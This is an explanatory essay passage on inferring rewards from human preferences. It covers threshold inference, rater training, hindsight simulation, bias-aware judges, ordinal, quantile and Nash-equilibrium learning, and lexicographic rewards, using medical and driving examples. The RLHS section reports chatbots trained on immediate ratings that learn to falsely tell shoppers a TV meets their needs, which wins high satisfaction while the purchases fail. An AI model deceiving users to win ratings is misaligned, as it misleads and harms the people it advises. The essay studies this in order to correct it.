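Treating is the better choice when q is above c, so we can infer the doctor's trade-off from her threshold. If she treats everyone whose chance of a heart attack is above 20%, then c = 0.2, and she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

To find the threshold, an observer needs to see borderline cases. If tests always showed for certain whether a patient was having a heart attack, every doctor would treat the sick and send the others home, whatever her value of c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no algorithm can then recover c reliably, however many decisions it sees. When there is uncertainty, the number of decisions that guarantees an estimate within ε of c, except with probability δ, is

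number of decisions = ln(2/δ) / (p × ε)

where p measures how common cases near the threshold are. If the patients' values of q are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p is 1. An observer who wants to be within 0.05 of c with 95% confidence then needs 74 decisions. They also prove that no method can do much better.

If a patient accepts a treatment that either cures or kills only when its cure rate is above c, then d = c/(1 − c). This threshold c is the same quantity that the standard gamble measures. Inferring it from observed decisions therefore has the same difficulty near certainty, because a small error in c causes a large error in d. If the cure rates on offer are spread evenly, 738 decisions would locate a threshold of 0.99 to within 0.005, but d could still be anywhere between 66 and 199.

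This approach also excludes luck from the data, because the observer uses what the person knew and chose, not what happened next. Suppose the driver checks a traffic forecast each day and takes the shortcut only when its chance of being clear is above 60%. The value of the 30-minute journey must then be 60% of the way from the value of being stuck to that of arriving in 10 minutes. This gives the correct value of 6, regardless of how any one trip turns out.

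The observer must know the probabilities the person was acting on. A hurried doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, the same number of decisions is enough. If the observer doesn't know which evidence she ignores, recovering c requires further technical conditions, and the number of decisions needed can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that the person minimises expected cost, so a doctor who overweights small risks would mislead the observer, just as the patient misled the interviewer.

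### Displays, training and wording

A developer can keep ordinary comparisons and try to get people to judge them the way the learner assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in three experiments and two follow-ups. They first taught all participants the rewards in a grid game, usually the delivery game, and hid those rewards from the learner. The table shows how many answers each preference model predicted when it assumed no noise. Each control group saw the same kind of comparisons, without the attempt to change how they judged.

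| What the researchers changed | Target model | People in changed group | Control accuracy | Accuracy after change | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each segment's score | Partial return | 39 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Displayed each segment's score | Regret | 43 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Trained people | Partial return | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes |
| Trained people | Regret | 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
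| Trained people, then switched games | Partial return | 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
| Trained people, then switched games | Regret | 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | No |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Regret | 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | No |
| Reworded the question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | No |
| Reworded the question, game with chance | Regret | 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | No |

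In the first experiment, the screen showed either the points earned in each segment or the points lost by not taking the best route. Nobody told people to use these numbers, but many evidently did. A developer who could display them would already know the reward function, so the experiment mainly shows that people's answers can change a lot while the rewards stay the same.

A developer can train participants without knowing the rewards of the final task. Participants learned to calculate one of the two scores and practised on 12 pairs with feedback. The researchers then asked them which path had the higher score, which is closer to a calculation than a preference. On a scale from 1 to 7, people trained on partial return rated their agreement with the rule 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for people trained on regret. So some of the answers that fitted partial return better may have described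 people's preferences less accurately.

Regret training in the delivery game had no measurable effect on people's answers when they then judged a space game with different rewards. The people trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained on partial return, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret had tired them. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead.

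The third experiment changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect, perhaps because regret already predicted people's answers fairly well.

The researchers also fitted rewards to the answers and tested the resulting policies. In most of the experiments, the changed answers led to near-optimal driving more often than the control answers did. The clearest exception was training on partial return, where the learner did badly even though people followed the rule. The data contained too few runs that ended early at the goal. A partial-return learner needs such runs to rule out a constant added to the reward at every step. Adding 50 simulated comparisons that included them improved the results.

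Only the last follow-up included chance, in the form of tunnels with random exits, so only it could show whether a better question stops people from rewarding luck. Regret predicted slightly fewer answers to the question about decision-making than it did in the control group, although that question was the natural candidate for reducing the bias. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to encourage judgements by change in expected return. It had no significant effect on that measure, but it unintentionally made the regret model fit significantly better.

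These groups were small, and the statistical tests treated each answer as a separate observation, although each person gave about 50. The significant results are therefore less certain than they look, and the tests could easily have missed an effect on how people treat luck.

### Simulated consequences

People may also give better feedback if they see more of a response's consequences before rating it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) study chatbots that advise shoppers. For example, a shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution asks which models have it. If the chatbot falsely names one, she may rate the advice highly, then find out after buying the television that it is useless to her. Training on immediate ratings rewards the false answer.

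Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. A language model simulates the purchase and whether the television then meets the shopper's needs. Because this outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, raising her expectations doesn't earn the chatbot a higher rating.

Liang and colleagues used a language model to play the shopper and supply the training comparisons. The true score was −1 if she bought something that failed her requirement, 0 if she bought nothing, and up to 1 if she bought something that met it at a good price. With immediate feedback, one chatbot reached a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average true score was −0.71. With hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and the true score was 0.18. The true score was still 0.12 when a much smaller model simulated the outcomes less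 accurately.

They then tested finished chatbots on 200 people. Before shoppers learned how their purchase turned out, they were about equally satisfied, rating the chatbot trained on immediate feedback 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained with hindsight 3.69. Afterwards, they rated the first chatbot 2.65 and the second 3.71. The return rate was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second.

In this shop, one simulated outcome is enough, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. One outcome isn't enough to judge the driver's shortcut, since a simulation might show a clear road or a blocked one. Liang and colleagues define the value of hindsight as an average over outcomes, which would cancel out luck. But their theorem about comparisons guarantees only that an evaluator who sees one run of each option will give answers that approach the ideal ones as the simulation extends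 further into the future. A longer simulation still shows her only one trip, which may have been lucky.

Suppose the shortcut is clear 55% of the time. Its average value is 5.5, so the driver should take the safe route, which is worth 6. Before each comparison, the simulator shows her one trip by each route, but the reward model receives only the name of the route. She prefers the shortcut whenever its trip is quick, so it wins 55% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. More answers would not help, because the fit averages wins and losses instead of the values of the trips. If she rated the trips 10, 6 and 0 instead, her ratings would average to the correct value for each route, but she would have to judge how far apart the outcomes are in value.

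Showing several outcomes in each comparison helps. If she sees 20 simulated trips by each route and adds up their values, she prefers the shortcut 25% of the time, finds the two equal 16% of the time and prefers the safe route the rest of the time, so the safe route now gets the higher reward. At the original odds of one in five, showing five trips instead of one reduces how often she mistakenly prefers the shortcut from 20% to under 1%.

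Showing the evaluator several outcomes is less useful when disasters are rare. If a treatment kills 1% of patients, a set of 20 simulated patients has an 82% chance of containing no deaths, and it takes about 300 patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one. It would be easier to tell the evaluator that 99 patients in 100 recover and one dies, as in the standard gamble.

A set of outcomes can also hide the evaluator's attitude to risk. Someone might take the shortcut on 20 ordinary evenings if the total time is shorter, but refuse it on an evening when she has a flight to catch. The simulated trips also depend on the simulator's odds. If those odds understate the chance of heavy traffic, showing more trips makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer.

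### Reasons and suspect answers

Comparisons become more informative if people say why they chose an option. When a person preferred "bridge, then clear road" to "junction, then jam", the algorithm split the reward gap equally among the four steps. If she adds that she liked the lack of traffic, a learner can keep the bridge and junction rewards at zero. The clear road then gets half the gap and the jam gets minus half of it, without a second comparison.

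A reason can also show what kind of judgement she made. "It got me home quickly" describes one trip, while "it's usually the faster road" describes a route and includes a belief the learner can check. But the learner can't tell from either reason how much better the preferred option was. People's explanations can also be wrong, and the learner then credits a feature that had little to do with the choice.

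Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to identify unreliable answers without asking people anything more. A language model acts as a judge. It reads a question, two possible answers and the person's choice, then estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. This probability sets a separate rationality coefficient for each comparison:

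β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

β multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. It falls from near 1 towards 0 as D rises, passing one half at D = θ, and k sets how sharply it falls.

Suppose three people choose answer B and one chooses answer A. With β = 1 for everyone, B's reward is 1.10 higher. If the judge suspects the three and their β drops to 0.1, A's reward is 1.64 higher instead, and at 0.01 it is 4.16 higher. The method can therefore correct the order, but the size of the gap now depends partly on how far the judge's suspicion lowers β, and the people answering didn't supply that number either.

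The experiments used questions with known answers. In one well-known example, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate. Most say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter and colleagues trained a small language model on data in which the biased answer won three times out of four. The model answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly before this training, 1.8% after ordinary training with β = 1, and 67.6% after training with the adjusted coefficients. When the biased answer won five times out of six, the adjusted method still reached 53.5%.

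The gains depended on how well the judge recognised each kind of bias. For the 21 kinds that it recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. For the four kinds where the judge was close to guessing, accuracy was at most 1 point higher. The researchers also needed some correct answers to calibrate the judge and choose k and θ.

A preference usually can't be checked against a correct answer. Suppose a patient refuses a treatment with a 1% risk of death. A judge might call this loss aversion, a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and discount her answer. But her refusal may be the attitude to risk that the agent needs to learn. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism but say they reinterpret answers only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally.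 That defence is convincing for the Linda problem, where people can see the mistake once somebody explains it, but weaker for the patient, who may understand the odds and still refuse.

Discounting the driver's preference for a lucky trip would also lose information, because she does prefer arriving in 10 minutes to arriving in 30.

### Keeping several possible rewards

Even with better questions, the answers may fit many rewards. An algorithm can keep a distribution over these rewards instead of choosing one, and account for the spread when it trains the agent. A cautious version maximises conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst part of the distribution, so that the agent avoids options that look bad under some plausible reward.

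The previous section gave some evidence that allowing for uncertainty can help. Averaging several reward models and scoring chatbot replies by the bottom of their score distribution both reduced the harm from faulty scores.

The spread is harder to use when the uncertainty is about a person's trade-offs. The patient in the earlier example gave answers that fit any d from 4 to 99. Suppose the algorithm treats 4, 19 and 99 as equally likely, and the agent can offer her a treatment that cures 96% of patients and kills the rest.

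The algorithm needs a common scale before it can average the three rewards. It could set unchanged to 0 and healthy to 1, as in the earlier examples, or set dead to 0 and healthy to 1. For any single value of d, both scales lead to the same choice.

| | Treat (unchanged = 0) | Don't treat (unchanged = 0) | Treat (dead = 0) | Don't treat (dead = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 4 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
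| d = 19 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| d = 99 | −3.00 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Average | −0.67 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Worst case | −3.00 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

With "unchanged" set to 0, the agent withholds the treatment, whether it maximises the average or the worst case. With "dead" set to 0, it gives the treatment under both rules. The patient's answers give no reason to prefer either scale, so choosing one adds information the patient didn't provide, just as choosing a single reward did.

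Caution is also an attitude to risk, and the patient may not share it. On the first scale, an agent that prepares for the worst case acts as if d were 99 and refuses every treatment with a cure rate below 99%. If the patient would, on reflection, accept a 90% chance of a cure, the agent denies her treatments that she wants and would probably cure her. A designer who sets the level of caution makes this trade-off for her.

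If the patient is available, the agent can use the disagreement between rewards to choose its next question. At a 96% cure rate, the decision changes at d = 0.96/0.04 = 24. By asking whether she would accept this treatment, the agent learns whether her d is above or below 24, and her answer settles the decision on either scale.

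## Can an agent learn from preferences without a single reward?

Asking a patient about her trade-offs improves the numbers in a reward function. Some researchers have instead dropped the single reward function and changed the agent's decision rule. With any of these new rules, the agent still has to decide whether to give the treatment that cures nine patients in ten and kills the tenth.

### Counting which option turns out better

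Joppen and Fürnkranz's ordinal tree search replaces the average reward of each move with a count of wins. It stores the outcomes that followed each move in simulation. It then calculates how often a random outcome of one move would beat a random outcome of another:

P(a beats b) = P(a's outcome is better) + ½ × P(the outcomes are equal)

A move's score is the average of this probability over all the other moves.

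When the only alternative is to do nothing, the agent still gives any treatment that cures more than half of patients, even if it kills the rest. It has no numerical penalty for death that a doctor could raise to prevent this.

This score is a form of Borda count, so a third option can again change the choice between two others. Suppose a risky treatment cures 60% of patients and kills 40%, while a mild one makes every patient slightly better. With only these two options, the risky treatment scores 0.6 and the mild one 0.4. If the agent may also do nothing, the risky treatment still scores 0.6, but the mild one beats doing nothing every time, so its score rises to 0.7 and the agent switches to it.

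Joppen and Fürnkranz tested ordinal search on seven video games with four computing budgets each. Over these 28 settings, it had an average rank of 1.6 among five algorithms, and standard tree search had 2.5. But in one digging game with the largest budget, ordinal search won 62.5% of the time and standard search won 75%. Standard search needed a numerical reward, so the researchers assigned lost, unfinished and won games to equal thirds of a scale from 0 to 1. They note that another scale would probably improve standard search's results.

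Counting wins protects an agent against errors in the scores, because a very wrong score can move an average a long way but can reverse only the comparisons it takes part in. Joppen, Strübig and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation*, added random noise to the scores in three games where most events are worth one point. When the noise had a standard deviation of 10, standard search won almost no games, while ordinal search still won many.

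The method needs more computation. Updating a move's score took 3 to 20 times as long as updating an average, though simulating the game takes up much of the total time. Memory use also grows with the number of different outcomes. Joppen and colleagues limit this by grouping neighbouring outcomes into buckets of about equal size, which did not significantly change how well the agents played.

*Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) extends the idea to neural networks and to tasks that give a reward at every step. For each action, the agent predicts how often each rank of reward will follow, giving later steps less weight. It converts these frequencies into shares and compares the actions as before. This now means comparing a random step from one future with a random step from another, which adds an assumption that no ranking of rewards contains. The shares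 also ignore how long a run lasts, so one good step looks the same as ten.

Zap and colleagues tested the method on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed arm. The ordinal agents mostly did about as well as ordinary ones. They did better than ordinary agents whose rewards the researchers had altered by subtracting the lowest reward and dividing by 100. But this alteration keeps the gaps between rewards in proportion, so the harm must have come from the smaller numbers or from the constant added at each step. The test is therefore weak evidence about the effect of wrong gaps. In the arm task, 1,000 rounds of training with neural networks took the ordinal agents about 13 hours, compared with 6.5 for ordinary ones. The researchers also assume that each action has only one possible result, so their agents never face a gamble like the treatment.

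### Judging a policy by one percentile

A quantile rule evaluates a policy by one point in its ranked outcomes, such as the 5th percentile. This is the outcome at which the probabilities, added from the worst outcome upward, reach 5%. Only the order of the outcomes matters. Zap and colleagues cite Gilbert and Weng's *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (2016) among earlier criteria for comparing ordinal rewards directly.

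The treatment has a 10% chance of death, so its 5th-percentile outcome is death. An agent that uses the 5th percentile refuses it and leaves the patient unchanged. The median outcome is a cure, so an agent that uses the median gives the treatment. An agent that uses percentile τ gives a treatment that either cures or kills whenever the chance of death is below τ. For this choice, the 5th percentile has the same effect as d = 19, and the median the same effect as d = 1. The user has to state a percentile instead of a penalty.

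The two kinds of rule differ when there are more options. Suppose one treatment cures 96% of patients and kills 4%, and another cures 94% and leaves 6% unchanged. The 5th-percentile outcome is a cure for the first treatment and "unchanged" for the second, so an agent using the quantile rule picks the first. The rule ignores anything that happens in fewer than 5% of cases, however bad it is. A reward with d = 19 gives the first treatment 0.20 and the second 0.94, so it favors the second.

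Judging plans by their 5th-percentile outcome can also make an agent abandon its own plan. Suppose a test will show which of two equally common conditions a patient has. With the first condition, she can stay unchanged or take a treatment that cures 96% of patients and kills 4%. With the second, 8% of patients die and the rest recover, regardless of treatment. Before the test, a plan to treat the first condition carries a 6% risk of death, so its 5th-percentile outcome is death. A plan not to treat it carries a 4% risk, and its 5th-percentile outcome is "unchanged", so the agent plans not to treat. If the test then shows the first condition, the risk of death from treatment is 4%, so the 5th-percentile outcome is a cure and the agent treats after all. The rule breaks the consistency condition in Colaço Carr and colleagues' theorem, so there may be no policy that is best at every point.

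Percentiles near the bottom also take a lot of data to measure. With 20 patients, the 5th percentile is the worst result. A treatment that kills 4% of patients would pass the test if the agent knew the true risk, but a sample of 20 patients has a 56% chance of including a death, which would make the treatment fail. Even with 1,000 patients, the treatment would wrongly fail about 7% of the time.

### Looking for a policy that no other beats

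A reward model scores one option at a time, whereas the preference model in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) takes two options and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. It learns these win rates directly from the answers instead of using the Bradley–Terry formula, so it can represent cycles.

The agent then treats its choice as a game against a rival policy. The chance that one policy beats another is the average win rate over the options each might produce. The agent looks for the policy whose worst result is best:

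chosen policy = the π that maximises the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π beats π′)

Every policy scores 1/2 against itself, so the minimum can't be higher than 1/2. Another theorem of von Neumann's guarantees that some policy has a minimum of 1/2 if the agent can choose at random. No rival beats this policy more than half the time. Game theorists call it a Nash equilibrium, and voting theorists call it a minimax or von Neumann winner.

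In the example of the three flats, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. An agent that always offers A loses every comparison to a rival that always offers C. If the agent offers each flat a third of the time, any flat the rival offers wins a third of the comparisons, loses a third and ties a third. Asking about one pair more often doesn't change this solution, because the preference model learns a separate win rate for each pair. With a reward model, repeating one question was enough to give a single flat the highest reward.

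When a cycle has uneven win rates, the agent offers each option with probability proportional to how far the win rate between the other two is from 50%. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 90%. These rates are 10, 20 and 40 points from 50%, so the agent offers C one time in seven, A two in seven and B four in seven. If every pair were compared equally often, a reward model would give C the highest reward, because C wins the most comparisons overall, and an agent maximizing that reward would always offer C.

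Munos and colleagues use a similar cycle to argue that random choice serves a divided population better. In their example, three groups of people each have one firm preference and are otherwise indifferent. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium gives the three replies probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%. If the groups shift to 36%, 32% and 32%, the probabilities become 32%, 32% and 36%. The same shift makes an agent trained on a reward model switch from always giving the first reply to always giving the second.

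This argument suits a chatbot that answers many people, but it applies less well to someone looking for a flat. She gets only one, and if her preferences form a stable cycle, there is always another flat she would rather have.

If one option beats every other by majority, the agent always chooses it. In the earlier example with three groups, it would choose A whether or not the data included C. But like a reward model, it learns only from win rates, so it would also leave out the information about Pell Grants.

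If people compare patients' outcomes in the medical gamble, the game leads to the same choice as counting wins. Winning comparisons and maximising reward can lead to different choices even when the Bradley–Terry formula fits perfectly. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three replies have rewards of 0, ln 2 and ln 9. A policy that gives the best reply a third of the time and the worst reply otherwise has an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the middle reply, but it wins only 49.5% of comparisons against the middle reply.

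### Training an agent against itself

In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove that an agent can find such a policy by playing against itself. Their method, SPO, compares each new run with 10 to 100 recent ones. The run's reward is the share of these comparisons it wins, divided equally among its steps. The agent therefore still trains on numerical rewards, but these change as its behaviour changes.

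With a cycle among three options, SPO found the right mixture almost exactly, while an agent with a reward model chose a single option. A simulated four-legged robot that had to obey a cyclic preference between directions traced full circles over the course of training. SPO also did better on a task where the agent had to earn as much as possible but stay below a limit in the last quarter of the run. When the preferences came from an ordinary reward function, SPO learned at least as fast as the reward-model agent. After the researchers reversed some answers at random, it did as well on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. Swamy and colleagues attribute the worse results to the lack of a fitted model that averages out mistakes. Programs supplied all the preferences in these experiments.

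Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD for language models, in which the current model competes with a blend of itself and the model it started from. As in ordinary RLHF, a penalty keeps the current model close to the starting one. They prove that, in a simplified setting, the latest policy approaches the equilibrium, so the algorithm doesn't have to store all the earlier policies.

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summaries, with Google's PaLM 2 language model as the judge. The best version of Nash-MD won 59.8% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF. A version that played only against itself won 48.9%, and one that trained against the fixed starting model won 14.8%. Munos and colleagues say these results don't show that either approach is better, because they had not fully tuned the settings and the methods relied on different fitted models.

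A preference model needs more information than a reward model. Ten options have ten rewards but 45 pairs, and without the Bradley–Terry formula, the win rates for A against B and B against C don't determine the rate for A against C. If nobody compared A with C, the network has to estimate that rate from similar pairs, which again adds information that isn't in the data. Training also needs at least two replies to every prompt, because each reply is scored by comparing it with another.

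Random choice could also become the norm, because in Liu and colleagues' model a large set of options rarely contains one that beats all the others.

### Ranking several rewards by priority

*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) introduces LORI, which uses several reward functions in order of priority. A lexicographic order works like a dictionary, which sorts words by their first letter and uses the second letter only to break ties. LORI relaxes this by treating two options' first rewards as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold ε, and then comparing their second rewards. It learns the rewards, their order and the thresholds from comparisons.

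The thresholds allow preferences to form a cycle. Suppose ε is 1 for both rewards, and options A, B and C have rewards of (−0.6, 2), (0, 0) and (0.6, −2). A beats B and B beats C, because each pair differs by only 0.6 on the first reward, so the second reward decides. But A and C differ by 1.2 on the first reward, so C beats A.

In the paper's cancer example, clinicians want to keep a patient's average white blood cell count above five and, once that is safe, to shrink the tumour. The test used 1,000 simulated courses of treatment and 1,000 comparisons that followed these priorities. LORI predicted 92.4% of new comparisons correctly, against 89.1% for a single reward function. A policy trained on LORI's rewards produced the preferred result in 68.9% of comparisons with a policy trained on the single reward. However, that figure has a margin of error of 15 points, and the simulated experts'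 choices exactly followed the choice model LORI uses.

The second example uses real decisions about who received donated livers in the United States. The data gave about 2.45 million comparisons, each between the patient who received an organ and another who could have. Patients were described by need, based on expected survival without a transplant, and by benefit, the extra days a transplant would add. Under a single reward function, one day of need was worth 1.6 days of benefit, whatever the size of the difference. LORI ranked need above benefit. When two patients' needs differed by more than about 65 days, practically no benefit could outweigh the difference. When their needs were closer than that, a difference in benefit of more than about 34 days determined the choice.

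This matches how the system works. It offers organs according to a score for how sick patients are, and doctors may then decline an offer that would benefit their patient too little. But the 65-day limit comes from fitting the model, and nobody stated it. The size of the gap between two rewards in an ordinary reward model comes from the fit in the same way.

Each of LORI's rewards is still a number, and the agent maximises its average. A treatment plan that gives 90% of patients a blood count of 5 and the other 10% a count of 2 has the same average as one that gives everyone 4.7, although a clinician may not think them equally safe. If survival comes first, the threshold sets how much risk of death the agent can trade for its other goals. With a threshold of zero, it never chooses a treatment that can kill if another carries no risk of death. With a threshold of five percentage points, it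 can choose one with a risk of up to 5%.

Joppen and Fürnkranz's algorithm that puts deaths first avoids numerical rewards at both levels, but it must test whether one treatment has caused significantly more deaths than another. A treatment that kills one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of causing no deaths among 500 patients, so the algorithm may find no difference between it and a harmless one. The risk it accepts therefore depends on how many patients it has observed and how strict the test is.

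### What the rules do with a lucky trip

Like the medical gamble, the driver's shortcut leads to either the best or the worst outcome, while the safe route leads to the middle one. The table shows when each rule takes such a gamble.

| Rule | Chance of success must be above | What sets this figure |
|---|---|---|
| Count wins | 50% | The rule itself |
| Compare 5th percentiles | 95% | The chosen percentile |
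| Find an unbeaten policy, with people comparing outcomes | 50% | The rule itself |
| Avoid the worst outcome first, with no threshold | Never takes it unless success is certain | The order of priority |
| Maximise average reward | d/(1 + d) | The gaps between rewards |

When the shortcut works one time in five, an agent using any of the first four rules avoids it, as long as people rank only the arrivals and the agent learns the odds from its own trips. An agent with a suitable numerical reward also avoids it, so dropping the reward function gives no extra protection against being misled by lucky outcomes.

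The alternatives fail in the same way as a reward model when they treat a lucky recording as evidence about the route. Suppose a preference model receives only the names of the two routes and the driver's first answer. It gives the shortcut a win rate of 100%, and the agent takes it every day. Fresh comparisons correct this, as they do for a reward model. If SPO compares new shortcut trips with stored safe ones, the shortcut wins only 20% of the time.

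People could instead compare the routes themselves, knowing the odds, and a preference model could store their answers. But Swamy et al. and Munos et al. both define a policy's win rate as an average over single runs or replies, so a lucky win counts as much as any other.

Counting wins favors the shortcut whenever it is clear more than 50% of the time, although the driver's own threshold is 60%. Comparing the routes by their 5th-percentile outcomes keeps her on the safe route even when the shortcut is clear 90% of the time. Using the 40th percentile would match her preferences exactly. To find that percentile, someone would have to ask her about gambles, and her answer would also determine how far apart the outcomes should be in a numerical reward.
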